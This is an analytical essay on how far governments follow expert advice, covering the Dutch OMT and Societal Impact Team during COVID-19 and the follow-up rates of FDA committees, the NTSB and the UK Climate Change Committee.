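Ministers could also influence the OMT before it gave its advice. For a time, they met on Sundays at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, and the OMT met on Mondays. Kluytmans told the inquiry that it sometimes felt as though a "shopping list" came down from the Sunday meeting. Once, the list came with a clear signal that the cabinet did not want to close the schools, before the OMT had advised on the question. The order of the meetings later changed.

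If the OMT then advised against closing the schools, the cabinet could accept the advice and appear to be following the science, even though it had already decided. The experts may also have ignored the signal and reached the same conclusion on medical grounds, as they had in March 2020. An observer who saw only the published advice and the decision couldn't tell which had happened.

Rutte had started the informal Catshuis meetings, along with similar sessions in his office in The Hague, because the official crisis committee had grown too large to decide quickly. The Dutch Safety Board understood the need for a smaller group but found that the change had effectively disabled the controls built into the formal structure. The change also left participants unsure how the informal meetings related to the formal process. If a small group settles on a preference on Sunday, there is little left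 to influence for a committee that is supposed to check later in the week whether measures are feasible.

Westerveld wanted the OMT to choose its own questions because she thought the health ministry's were often politically coloured. The wording of a question can settle part of the answer. For example, asking which year groups can return to school on Monday assumes that some can. Ministries still have good reasons to ask about the decisions they face, and experts who set their own agenda might answer less urgent questions.

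De Jonge may even have told the chair of the OMT what advice he would like to receive. Munnik claims that he sometimes did, and credits the current affairs programme *Nieuwsuur* with uncovering this. Her claim deserves less weight than Kluytmans's testimony because she is a critic of the government's policy and was writing an opinion piece, but the two accounts are compatible.

In February 2022, *Nieuwsuur* reported extensively on changes to the text of the OMT's advice. Opposition members of parliament were particularly worried by reports that civil servants had watered down recommendations on face masks in residential care. According to DutchNews.nl's *Minister rules out civil service ‘interference’ in OMT Covid reports* (2022), Ernst Kuipers, who had succeeded De Jonge as health minister, told them in a debate that May that officials had only asked questions and suggested clarifications,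 but admitted that this could look like an attempt to influence the OMT. Westerveld still said in 2026 that the cabinet had sometimes suggested changes to the substance.

It can be hard to tell whether a change clarifies advice or weakens it. Suppose a draft recommends masks for staff in care homes, and an official asks whether this means all staff or only those who look after infected residents. The question addresses a real ambiguity, but the narrower reading may also halve the number of masks the ministry has to find during a shortage. Judging such a change would require the drafts, the official's message and the experts' reasons for accepting it, since they may have agreed because the official spotted a mistake or because they wanted to stay on good terms with the ministry.

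Kuipers announced in the same debate that the OMT's advice would from then on be published before it went to the ministry. Journalists fairly clearly brought about this change, since the debate was about the interference that *Nieuwsuur* had reported three months earlier. Publishing the advice first should make it harder for officials to negotiate changes in private. It also prevents ministers from presenting the advice and their decision together, so a departure from the advice becomes more visible and more embarrassing.

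But the change does nothing to prevent pressure on the experts before they write their advice. A ministry can still choose the questions, and a minister can still tell the chair which answer they want. The change also came too late for the hardest decisions of the pandemic, because the government had already moved to a long-term approach in April 2022.

### The advice that carried less weight

Even without interference, the OMT could tell the cabinet only part of what it needed to know. Its members were medical doctors, epidemiologists and virologists. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Approach to COVID-19 crisis Part 3* (2023), their advice covered about the next three weeks and dealt mostly with the spread of the virus and the harm it would do. In April 2020, the government's planning agencies and other advisory councils began advising on the social consequences and long-term effects,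 sometimes without being asked. The Board found that this advice had less influence on policy than the OMT's, especially when infections were rising again.

Klaas Dijkhoff, who led Rutte's party in parliament in 2020, agreed. According to Nieuws.nl's *Dijkhoff* (2026), he told the inquiry that signals about the measures' social consequences were never treated as equal to the OMT's advice. Parliament had called for more diverse expertise in April 2020, but the government did not set up the Societal Impact Team until 2022.

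The Safety Board's first report suggests several reasons for the imbalance. The OMT's main subject could be measured in figures, such as the reproduction number of the virus and the number of patients in intensive care. Early in the crisis, nobody had comparable numbers for the effects on mental health or livelihoods, and decision-makers quickly set aside evidence that had no numbers. The OMT's figures were less reliable than they looked, because they lagged behind the spread of the virus and depended on scarce tests. The OMT also had better access to decision-makers, since its chair advised nearly every crisis team, while the bodies that studied society more broadly had no permanent role in the decisions.

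More than half of all COVID-19 deaths in the Netherlands up to September 2020 occurred in nursing homes. The government concentrated on hospitals and intensive care, and nursing homes initially received few of the scarce resources, such as protective equipment. The Board attributed this partly to the health ministry's reliance on information from a healthcare field in which hospitals had a stronger voice than long-term care. The problem extended well beyond the OMT, but a broader advisory team might have noticed it sooner.

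The cabinet also used the OMT's own advice selectively. The Board found that the OMT pointed out the wide margins of uncertainty in its forecasts, but the government mostly treated the middle value as the most likely outcome and gave limited attention to extreme scenarios. Suppose a forecast gives a range of 400 to 1,600 intensive care patients, with a middle value of 800. A cabinet that prepares for 800 is using the experts' figures but ignoring their warning that twice as many patients might arrive.

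The Board recommended that the government protect the independence of administrators as decision-makers and experts as advisers, partly so that people could trace how it reached its decisions. It also wanted the government to get separate advice on acute and long-term problems and explicitly consider both in each decision. Rutte conceded part of this criticism at his second hearing in September 2026. Skipr's *Rutte bij coronaverhoor* (2026) reported that he thought the cabinet should have reflected more often on whether it was making the right choices. He suggested that in the next crisis the people most involved should meet every six to eight weeks to discuss the deeper choices behind the daily problems. Such meetings might give long-term advice more time, but if only those people attend, they could easily overlook the same things again.

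### The Red Team

The Red Team was a group of independent experts who advised the government without being asked. It grew out of an exercise that De Jonge began in July 2020 to learn from the first wave. Participants included Wim Schellekens, a former chief health inspector, the health economist Xander Koolman and the epidemiologists Arnold Bosman and Amrish Baidjoe. Several of them had already discussed the OMT's advice on Twitter, and Schellekens later said the meeting with the minister had missed its purpose. Around the end of the month they wrote to De Jonge to ask for stricter measures. Their letter attracted much press attention, and the group soon added eight more experts.

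De Jonge refused to make the Red Team an official advisory body, so it relied on publicity. It published its own assessments of infection rates and proposals for new measures, and its members appeared often in the media, which called it a "shadow OMT". Members of parliament invited it to informal hearings. OMT member Andreas Voss feared that people would comply less with the rules if they heard conflicting advice, and fellow member Marion Koopmans feared that the group would fuel unrest.

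The two teams disagreed about how much evidence a recommendation needs. The OMT was reluctant to propose restrictions that might later prove useless, and for months it held that no sound evidence supported wearing face masks in most public places. The Red Team argued for precaution because the virus would spread further while experts waited for good evidence. Neither approach is obviously right. The OMT's approach protects people from pointless restrictions and experts from embarrassment, but it can be slow when infections double every few days.

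Wallenburg and colleagues found that the Red Team approached mayors, health ministry officials and journalists, and pointed to countries with stricter policies. Teachers' associations and some OMT members supported it. In the researchers' analysis, this let people who wanted a tougher approach press for it outside the official procedure. They also argue that the Dutch media gave experts who wanted stricter measures ample room and were much more reluctant to criticise restrictions. They give examples but no count of coverage, so it is hard to know how strong the tendency was.

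They see the full lockdown of mid-December 2020 as the point at which the tougher approach prevailed. But they also report that the OMT's own advice prompted it, while mayors warned about crowded shopping streets and hospital and nursing home directors feared that patients would overwhelm their facilities. The government might well have imposed the same lockdown even without the Red Team.

The Red Team's call for mandatory face masks did become policy. On 28 October 2020, the government drafted a rule requiring them in indoor public spaces. The World Health Organization and some Dutch mayors had also supported wider use, so it's unclear how much the Red Team influenced the change.

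According to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter OMT-tegenhanger*, Baidjoe testified in 2026 that the Red Team had only polite conversations with the OMT, without discussing substance, and that Van Dissel had advised it to deliver its criticism mainly through the media. He recognised some of the group's feedback in later OMT advice, but did not know whether it came from the Red Team or whether the OMT had reached the same conclusions independently. Rutte told the inquiry that the cabinet had listened to critics who suggested improvements, as Nieuws.nl's *Rutte* (2026) reported. In these statements, neither man identified a decision that changed because of the Red Team. The group's standing declined from January 2021, after the media criticised a proposal to separate old and vulnerable people from the young and healthy.

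### When the cabinet departed from the OMT's advice

The cabinet followed the OMT less closely as the crisis went on. In the second wave it drew on more sources and sometimes decided against the team's advice. De Jonge told the inquiry that ministers gradually weighed more considerations. In November 2020, for example, the government closed museums, theatres, swimming pools and libraries after alarming signals from the healthcare sector, although hospital admissions were already falling. It wanted to give hospitals room to catch up on postponed treatment.

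After the school closure, the cabinet's clearest departure from the OMT's advice came in April 2021. The Safety Board reported that the cabinet eased measures sooner than the OMT had advised, acting at the first signs that infections were stabilising rather than waiting for them to fall. The cabinet ended the curfew on 28 April. By then the oldest and most vulnerable people had received their vaccines, and ministers felt growing public pressure to reopen the country.

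By June, the cabinet estimated that access to acute care was no longer at risk and decided to reopen even faster. This does not prove that the OMT was wrong to advise against the risk the cabinet took in April, because a risk can be unwise even if nothing goes badly, and vaccination was making the country safer every week. The school closure of March 2020 is just as difficult to assess. Infections stabilised in April and schools began to reopen in May, but the government had closed so much else at the same time that nobody can isolate the effect of closing schools.

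The Board found that ministers did not always explain such choices to the public or to parliament. This made it hard to check whether the cabinet had rejected the experts' view of the danger or had accepted it and decided that reopening was worth the risk.

In the summer of 2021, the government's advisers warned that if the virus circulated more widely, many people who never needed intensive care could still suffer lasting illness, and others would be harmed by delays to their treatment. The cabinet wanted to keep society open and continued to use the same indicators, with adjusted values, to decide when to act. These included intensive care figures, which did not capture the damage the advisers had warned about. That autumn the delta variant pushed infections up again, and by December, with omicron also spreading, the country was back in lockdown. At that point, 38% of hospitals reported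 that they could no longer provide critical planned care within six weeks. New variants and exhausted staff explain much of this, so the cabinet's refusal to change course is not solely to blame.

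## What did a Dutch body that gave points of attention achieve?

The Societal Impact Team (in Dutch, Maatschappelijk Impact Team) started work in September 2022 to advise the Dutch government on the social and economic effects of its pandemic policy. By the spring of 2024 it had published four formal reports. The cabinet endorsed the main points of all four, and twice it chose a course that the team favoured and the OMT's medical experts did not. But the team was formed after the worst of the epidemic was over, and it never advised on closing schools or shops during a wave of infections.

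### A counterpart to the OMT

The government had already tried lighter ways of informing ministers about social effects. Officials first ran a "broad societal test" alongside the OMT's advice, according to *Evaluatie Maatschappelijk Impact Team (MIT)* (de Craen, Ehrismann and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation by the consultancy Andersson Elffers Felix. From February 2021, the planning agencies and the public health institute wrote short reflections on each package of measures. In its first advice, the Maatschappelijk Impact Team wrote that decision-makers had not always fully weighed these insights. A small group had been making decisions in crisis mode, focused on the very short term, and most social data arrived too slowly to be useful.

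In May 2022, twelve parliamentary parties and groups backed a motion asking the cabinet to set up a new team before the autumn, with equal standing to the OMT. In *Nota t.b.v. BWO Corona 2 juni 2022* (2022), a discussion paper for the ministers dealing with COVID-19, officials proposed that, to give the teams equal standing in practice, the new team's chair would attend any meeting about measures that the OMT's chair attended. They also wrote that by creating the team, politicians would commit themselves to weighing its advice seriously, which prospective members had made an important condition for joining. The officials planned to have the main ministers confirm this commitment in a conversation.

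The commitment did not become a legal duty. The August 2022 decree by the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment) contains no obligation to reply to the team or follow its advice. The team's task was to advise the ministry's secretary-general, its top civil servant, on the social and economic consequences of the cabinet's proposals. The ministry undertook to ask for advice whenever the cabinet was preparing measures against the virus. The team could also give advice unasked, and it chose which consequences to examine.

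The decree explicitly allowed the team to make recommendations, so it was not limited to points of attention. But the team could put a report on its website only after the minister had sent it to parliament, and the minister had no fixed deadline for doing so. The team also had no right to demand information from a ministry.

Officials were to stay out of the content of the team's advice, but they handled it once it was written. The secretary-general added a note for the minister, which could compare the advice with the OMT's. The ministries then weighed all the advice together and drew up one proposal for the cabinet. The team's reach was also limited because it was mainly supposed to comment on measures that others had proposed, whereas the OMT could propose its own measures against the virus.

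### The first advice and the cabinet's answer

On 18 September 2022, the secretary-general asked the team for points of attention that the ministries could discuss among themselves, and asked what the government might still be missing in its preparations for a new season of infections. The request was informal because the team, less than three weeks old, was still setting itself up. Its members met once online, commented in two written rounds, and consulted patient organisations, a mayor and representatives of several economic sectors. They finished *Fit voor het najaar* ("Fit for the autumn") ten days after the request.

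The document lists ten subjects as points of attention, but under each one the members also told the cabinet what to do. For example, they wanted people to be able to get a vaccination at any time, and they recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on the Irish model to discuss the hardest dilemmas. They only occasionally raised a problem without recommending a response. They noted, for instance, that young people who had entered the labour market during the crisis might have made a false start, but proposed nothing specific to help them.

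Kuipers, Adriaansens and van Gennip (2023), the ministers of health, economic affairs and social affairs, replied on 13 January, after the autumn named in the title had ended. They combined their reply with a response to a much larger report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which had set out five scenarios for the future of the virus. They considered most of what the team had recommended to be covered already by the government's existing efforts. They called the team's text both "points of attention" and "recommendations", apparently seeing no important difference between the terms.

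The table follows four pieces of advice from the team's text to the cabinet's response.

| What the team advised | How specific it was | What the cabinet did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Write outbreak plans for government itself, as many economic sectors had done | Named the subjects (public services, their procurement and public space), but no deadline | Chose the subject for extra action |
| Make one team in government responsible for communication about the virus, with one helpdesk and one website, and enlist employers, doctors and others to spread the message | Very specific | Pointed to an existing toolkit for employers, but listed no single team among its current work on communication |
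| Redesign financial support so that it helps businesses stay open and adapt, and announce it in advance | Clear about the direction, silent on amounts and conditions | Restated its policy of April 2022 and promised the results of a study on more targeted support |
| Push hard for a healthy lifestyle | Vague, apart from a suggestion to speed up existing national agreements on prevention and sport | Endorsed the prevention agreement and listed programmes already under way |

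The last row shows how easily a minister can agree with general advice. Hardly any health minister opposes a healthy lifestyle, and a large ministry nearly always has a programme that already fits, so the ministers could endorse the advice in full without changing anything.

The team had asked for financial support to be aimed at keeping businesses open, which the cabinet did not already do. Under the April 2022 policy, the cabinet would consider support only if the government closed a sector completely and for a long time. Otherwise, businesses would have to treat waves of infection as an ordinary commercial risk. The ministers deferred the matter by pointing to the study.

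According to de Craen and colleagues, the ministers picked four subjects for extra action: a broad social perspective, attention to vulnerable people, plans for government itself, and the use of calm periods to think through bad ones. The first, second and fourth were also among the general lessons of the WRR's report, so the cabinet might well have chosen them without the team's advice. The plans for government are the best candidate for the team's own influence, since its members had pointed out that no such plans were known to exist. The evaluators report only that the government was working on the four subjects, for instance in the health ministry's programme on pandemic preparedness, and not that it had finished a plan.

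### Two requests with a deadline

The team's next two reports answered questions about decisions that the cabinet was about to take. On 4 January 2023, the social affairs ministry asked about two measures for travellers from China, where the spread of the virus was causing concern: masks on flights and a compulsory test before departure. The team had two days to respond. It judged both measures relatively light because they would affect few people and would not restrict the transport of goods. It also noted that if other EU countries introduced the measures and the Netherlands did not, more travellers might fly through the Netherlands and cause unrest there. But the measures could also harm relations with China and lead to the exclusion of Dutch people of Chinese or other Asian descent.

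The team advised the cabinet to adopt the measures as part of a common European approach. The OMT also wanted European countries to act together, but it saw little epidemiological benefit in the measures and did not recommend them on those grounds. The cabinet adopted them and informed parliament on 6 January.

The cabinet appeared to side with the social advisers over the medical ones, but it was coordinating its policy with other EU governments and might have joined them whatever the team had written. Its decision matched the team's advice more closely on one detail. The team had asked the cabinet to prevent the exclusion of Dutch people of Chinese descent, and the cabinet stressed that the rules applied to everyone travelling from China, not to one population group. This makes some influence plausible, although such reassurance is easy for a government to give.

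In February 2023, the ministry asked about ending the remaining official advice on COVID-19, such as testing and staying at home after a positive result. The team advised the government to wait until the virus was endemic, meaning that it circulated permanently at a more predictable level. The OMT had concluded that the virus was already endemic, but nobody told the team. On 10 March the cabinet dropped the advice because the endemic phase had begun. This decision was compatible with both reports, but it relied on the OMT's judgement that the virus was already endemic.

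The same report contained the clearest sign of the team's influence. The team wanted the government to keep providing free masks and self-tests to medically vulnerable people and people on very low incomes. The OMT thought that medically vulnerable people no longer needed the self-tests. The cabinet followed the team's advice, so on this point it can't just have been following the medical experts. It may still have wanted to continue the scheme anyway, since withdrawing free tests from sick people is unpopular. The evaluators mention no earlier draft in which the cabinet had planned to end the scheme.

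### Long COVID and parliament

In June 2023, the team used its right to give unsolicited advice and published a report on the social consequences of long COVID. The team estimated that more than 5% of the Dutch population had lasting symptoms and that these severely limited about 90,000 people. It described the effects on work, education and family life, and called for more medical and social knowledge of the illness, partly so that patients could get care more easily.

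The social affairs ministry took more than three months to respond. It endorsed the advice, referred mostly to initiatives already running, and announced no new action. The report would count as a failure if judged only by the cabinet's response, but members of parliament raised it in a debate on long COVID, asked written questions and passed motions partly because of it. Some of the people whom de Craen and colleagues interviewed also credited the team with contributing to the cabinet's funding for tackling the illness, but they could not separate its contribution from that of patient organisations, which had also been pressing for it.

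The team's right to advise unasked therefore let it reach parliament, which the decree barely mentioned. If a minister answers a report by listing existing programmes, members of parliament can use the report to ask why those programmes are not enough.

### What the evaluators found

The decree required the team to report on its own performance before its two-year term ended. The team preferred an outside evaluation to avoid a conflict of interest, so the social affairs ministry hired Andersson Elffers Felix. The consultants studied documents, interviewed 41 people and tested their first findings in two group meetings. The team's members, experts and staff were the largest group of interviewees, but the consultants also spoke to the minister, health ministry officials, the OMT's secretary, unions and employers. The consultants recorded what the people involved thought of individual reports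 and did not judge the quality of those reports themselves.

De Craen and colleagues concluded that the team's advice had a visible impact. They based this largely on the cabinet's letters and a parliamentary debate, which is weak evidence, because ministers who have set up an advisory body at parliament's request have good reason to write that they value its work, and they can agree with advice that did not influence them. Elsewhere in their report, the evaluators were more cautious and found that nobody could properly establish how far the team had broadened the cabinet's deliberations. Some officials and partner organisations thought the advice on travellers from China had added a perspective. Others found the team's advice too abstract and said that ministers had already been considering whether measures were proportionate.

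The findings on independence were also mixed. The government housed the team at the Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP) to keep it at a distance from the ministries, and the evaluators describe no case in which officials changed its text. But the staff were on loan from ministries or on contracts that the social affairs ministry had arranged. The team's 2023 budget was about €1.6 million, mostly for personnel. Its secretary could spend up to €100,000 without permission, and the team said it could not afford a panel of citizens for regular surveys. In 2024 it had two policy advisers instead of the planned three. Some of its permanent experts regularly sent deputies, and the economic and environmental planning agencies eventually stopped attending routinely.

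When the team had no research on a question, such as the effects of working from home, it asked trade associations and other organisations with practical knowledge. Some interviewees worried that this would mix knowledge with the interests of those organisations and weaken the team's authority, while others saw no such danger. The OMT had less trouble of this kind because medical evidence is usually easier to separate from the wishes of an interest group.

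The team was visible mainly in parliament. Its chair gave members three technical briefings between September 2022 and May 2023, each alongside the chair of the OMT, much as the motion's supporters had intended. The evaluation contains no measure of press coverage or of how many people had heard of the team. Fame had both helped and harmed the OMT, since ministers could use its authority to avoid defending their own decisions. Ministers seem not to have needed the Societal Impact Team for that purpose, because the government was imposing very few measures that they had to justify.

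### Form, timing or position?

The first advice was presented as points of attention, but the members made recommendations in it and the ministers responded to them as recommendations, so the label explains little about what the advice achieved. The specificity of each recommendation mattered more, because outsiders could compare specific advice with the decision. The evaluators found that the early advice was often too abstract and that later reports became more concrete. One explanation from inside the team for the abstract advice was that few members had experience of running a public organisation.

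This also limits what the Dutch case can show about points of attention as a form of advice. The team never gave a Dutch minister a report containing only such points. The brief remark about young people on the labour market comes closest, but one remark is too little evidence to show whether ministers ignore points of attention more often than recommendations.

The team was at a disadvantage because it reported to the social affairs ministry, while the health ministry and the public health institute controlled most of the information about the virus. After a crisis exercise in October 2022, the OMT's chair promised to share confidential assessments with the team if the health minister agreed each time, but the team never received any. Before the decision on travellers from China, the health ministry asked the institute for advice to prepare for European talks, and the team heard of this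 only shortly before its own deadline. Yet in those same weeks the cabinet adopted the measures that the team supported. An adviser in a less central ministry can evidently succeed on some points, at least when the central ministry doesn't feel strongly about them.

The calm period, in which the cabinet had few decisions to take, explains more than either. In a year and a half, only two of the team's reports fed directly into a decision. Those two show the clearest signs of influence, while the more general reports mostly received agreement and references to existing policy. With only four reports, this pattern could be a coincidence. The two urgent reports also differed in other ways, because the ministry had formally requested them and their questions were narrow. But the pattern fits Carol Weiss's view that research has a direct effect only when officials face a well-defined decision.

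The calm period also made the advice easy to follow. Free self-tests for a limited group and a careful sentence about Chinese travellers required no sacrifice from the rest of the country. In a severe wave, the team might have advised the cabinet to keep schools open while hospitals were filling up and the OMT wanted schools closed. The team's record doesn't show what ministers would have done then. The Dutch Safety Board had found that social advice had less influence when infections were rising, but no social team had a formal place beside the OMT in those years.

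Many interviewees doubted that the team could have advised fast enough at the height of the epidemic, when ministers sometimes gave the OMT 48 hours. Social effects range from young people's mental health to relations with China, and researchers often need months to measure them. The team met a very short deadline for the request about Chinese travellers, but that was a small question. It practised on a larger one in the exercise of October 2022, but no lives or livelihoods were at stake, and the evaluators did not think that records of the exercise could show how ministers would treat the advice in a real crisis.

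### From sleep to standby

De Craen and colleagues considered whether the government should keep the team running, abolish it, or put it "to sleep" with a plan for waking it quickly. They saw little reason to keep it running because nobody needed urgent advice and other institutions could study the long-term effects. A committee without a crisis might also lose authority, or stretch its remit to stay relevant. Abolishing it would mean starting from nothing in the next pandemic. They therefore recommended putting it to sleep, with the SCP keeping a draft decree, instructions and an up-to-date list of possible members. The minister would appoint new members only when a crisis came.

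The evaluators also considered stronger legal forms for the team. A statutory advisory council would have had firmer guarantees of independence but would have taken the government longer to set up. A unit inside the SCP could start faster but might lack the independent stature to match the OMT. The evaluators suggested exploring the SCP unit and setting up another temporary committee if that proved unsuitable.

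In the Maatschappelijk Impact Team's *Reactie MIT bij eindrapport evaluatie* (2024), a letter to the secretary-general, the team's chair and secretary disputed the idea that social science is too slow for a crisis. They attributed the lack of fast data to policy choices. Their example was the public health institute's behavioural unit, which the health ministry had funded. During the pandemic, the unit ran 21 rounds of one survey and 38 of another, and produced 30 pieces of advice on the same short cycle as the OMT. This is strong evidence that social research can be quick, though surveys of behaviour and well-being are easier to repeat every few weeks than studies of lost schooling or bankruptcies.

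They were less careful in describing their own success. They wrote that the evaluators had found the team to be an important counterweight to the "dominant medical frame", but on the page they cited, the evaluators reported only that interviewees saw this as the team's greatest actual or potential value.

The team wanted to stay active between crises. It proposed that a core of members keep meeting every six months, take part in exercises and maintain a network of experts, with a small secretariat. It also wanted a legal guarantee that, in a crisis, the government would seek advice on social effects and weigh it in its decisions. The team thought it was misleading to compare it with the OMT, which also meets only when an outbreak requires it. The OMT can rely on a permanent public health institute with statutory tasks, while the team would have no legal or organisational basis once its decree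 expired.

On 26 April 2024, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2024) told parliament that it would not extend the decree in its existing form. Van Gennip, the minister, agreed with the evaluators that an active committee was less urgent outside a pandemic, and she saw the team's value mainly in urgent advice. She rejected the word "sleep" and adopted the team's own term, *waakstand* (standby), because the team had to be ready when the government needed it. But she did not promise the standing core the team had meant by it. She still wanted to examine, among other things, the legal form of a standby committee and the role of its chair, members and secretariat. She hoped to settle the details before the decree expired at the end of August.

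The team still had two reports to finish. One, written with the Council for Public Health and Society and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, was to assess the social impact of the measures that the Public Health Act allows. The ministry had asked the team to rank the measures by impact, and the team added its own question about how the law could make governments consider social effects. The last report, planned for the summer of 2024, was to cover the data and research that advisers would need to assess social effects quickly, and to include a framework for weighing measures against each other. The team had described this framework in its first advice as one of its most important aims. Van Gennip promised to use both reports in designing the standby arrangement. When she wrote her letter, nobody had yet tried the framework on a real decision.

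## How often do governments follow advice they are free to ignore?

Governments follow most of the advice that researchers have counted. Two large studies found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, acted in line with 78% and 88% of its expert committees' recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reports a rate of 82% for its safety recommendations. These figures don't measure how often advice changed a decision, because they also include cases where the recipient would have made the same decision anyway.

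### Votes on new medicines

Before the FDA decides on a medicine, it can ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The vote does not bind the agency, but it is unusually easy to check whether the agency followed it, because the panel usually answers yes or no and the FDA eventually has to do the same.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared recommendations with final actions for 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the FDA held 759 committee meetings in those years, but only 404 included a vote, so nearly half produced nothing to compare with a decision.

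*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. In its data, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%, and the agency was usually more lenient than its advisers when the two disagreed. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that a committee had voted against, and all but 5 of the 147 that a committee had supported.

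Much of the difference comes from when researchers check the outcome. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the new drugs with a favourable vote and held back 88% of those with an unfavourable one. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the first group and was still holding back 67% of the second. Approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. A company may have run another trial during the longer wait, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the agency overruled its committee.

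A committee advised the FDA to delay its decision on pembrolizumab for one type of breast cancer until further trial results came in, and the agency waited for them. Committee members also voted to delay a decision on selinexor, another cancer drug, until trial results came in, but the FDA approved it before they arrived. In most cases where the agency approved a drug after a negative vote, it did not reconvene the committee to review any new data.

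Even unrelated votes and decisions would often match, because both committees and the FDA say yes most of the time. In the set of 207 votes on new drugs, committees supported 147 and the FDA approved 162. If someone shuffled the votes at random among the drugs, the expected rate of agreement would be

(147/207 × 162/207) + (60/207 × 45/207) ≈ 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The actual agreement rate for these drugs was 88%, about 26 points above the roughly 62% expected if votes and decisions were unrelated. Votes and decisions are therefore related, but the votes did not necessarily cause the decisions, since the committee and the agency's own reviewers read the same trials. Daval and colleagues mention three possible explanations: the committees persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA organises the meetings to favour the answer it wants.

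### Safety recommendations and the duty to reply

The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it tracks each one until it closes the file. Its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* counts more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967, of which the board closed 82% as "acceptable". Another 1,143 were still open on 30 September 2025. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page equates "closed acceptable action" with successful implementation and notes that closing a file usually takes several years.

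The board rates the responses to its own advice. It understands the technical details better than an outsider would, but a high success rate also reflects well on the board. The figure includes many recipients outside government. After a gas explosion killed seven workers at a Pennsylvania candy factory in 2023, the board sent recommendations to two federal agencies, all 50 states, several trade associations, the gas company and the factory's owner, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

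The results look less impressive for one agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. *Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed the board's aviation recommendations since 2000. The board had addressed 1,396 of the 1,752 to the FAA. Nearly 25% of these ended as "unacceptable" or were replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, the board rated the FAA's response to about a third as unacceptable, and 15 had been open for more than ten years.

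In some of these failures, the government followed part of the advice. In 2006, a regional jet took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky, and 49 people died. The board asked the FAA to require all types of commercial aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots of such mistakes. The FAA required it for airlines but not for other for-hire flights, and the board closed the file without accepting the response. By the definition used here, the FAA heeded that advice, because it changed the rules for most passengers.

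US law also backs the board's recommendations with something close to a comply-or-explain rule. According to OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. A related provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the board to notify two committees of Congress when a required report is more than 30 days late.

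An older audit suggests that the duty to reply led to replies more reliably than to action. *Aviation Safety*, by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA nearly always answered the board on time. But most of the replies reviewed left out the estimated dates, so the auditors couldn't readily tell whether the FAA was keeping its promises. The FAA generally agreed with the recommendations it received from the board and two other watchdogs, and by October 1995 it had carried out 64% of them. Nobody knows what the share would have been without the duty to reply.

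The UK's Climate Change Committee has a shorter record under a similar duty. It recommends a legal cap on national emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, and a government that sets a different cap must publish its reasons. Between 2009 and 2021, ministers set all six budgets in line with the committee's main figure, but they were slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed for the country's 2030 target. Accepting a cap for the 2030s is politically easier than changing how people heat their homes, because the minister will probably have left office before the cap takes effect, whereas voters react to heating changes within weeks.

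| Body and period | Sample | Share followed | What counted as followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees, 2008–2015 | 376 meetings with votes | 78% | The FDA's final action agreed with the recommendation |
| FDA committees, drugs only, 2010–2021 | 298 votes | 88% | The FDA's action by November 2022 agreed with the majority |
| NTSB, all recipients, 1967–2025 | More than 15,682 recommendations | 82% | The NTSB closed the file as acceptable |
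| FAA, advice from three watchdogs, as of October 1995 | Recommendations that auditors reviewed | 64% | The FAA had carried out the recommendation |
| UK Climate Change Committee, 2009–2021 | 6 carbon budgets | 6 of 6 | Ministers set the cap in line with the main figure |

### Why the rates do not compare

Each body chooses what to recommend, and that choice affects its score in the table at least as much as the government's willingness to listen. The table is therefore not a ranking with the climate committee at the top.

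Suppose a ministry faces 100 decisions. On 60 of them it already plans to do what its advisers think best. On the other 40 it plans something else, and frank advice would change its mind on 10. Three advisory bodies with the same expertise could then end up with very different records:

| Advisory body | Recommendations | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank: advises on all 100 decisions | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 |
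| Cautious: stays silent on 35 of the 40 disputed ones | 65 | 65 | 100% | 5 |
| Padded: gives the frank advice and adds 100 things the ministry is already doing | 200 | 170 | 85% | 10 |

The cautious body has a perfect acceptance rate because it raises only the 5 disputed matters on which it is sure of success, but it changes half as many decisions as the frank body. The padded body has a higher acceptance rate than the frank one but no more influence. An official could also raise the ministry's acceptance rate by asking easier questions.

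Observers can also underestimate an advisory body's influence. If a ministry expects a frank advisory body to criticise a plan, it may correct the plan before the advice arrives. An observer would then record only that the advice agreed with the ministry, even though the ministry changed the plan because it expected criticism.

Easy recommendations can inflate an advisory body's adoption rate even when the body doesn't intend it. The NTSB recommended that the US pipeline regulator publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt a safety management system. The regulator published one in March 2025, and the board listed the recommendation as adopted. A simple count treats that bulletin the same as a rule that would require every small charter company to install flight recorders. The board has asked the FAA for such a rule since 2016 and has repeated the request five times.

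Governments can also keep their acceptance rate high by seeking less advice. Daval and colleagues found that FDA drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021, while the rate of agreement stayed fairly steady. They cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that committees reviewed before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. An agency that always follows its advisers but consults them on only 6% of drugs relies on them less than one that consults them on every drug and sometimes rejects their advice.

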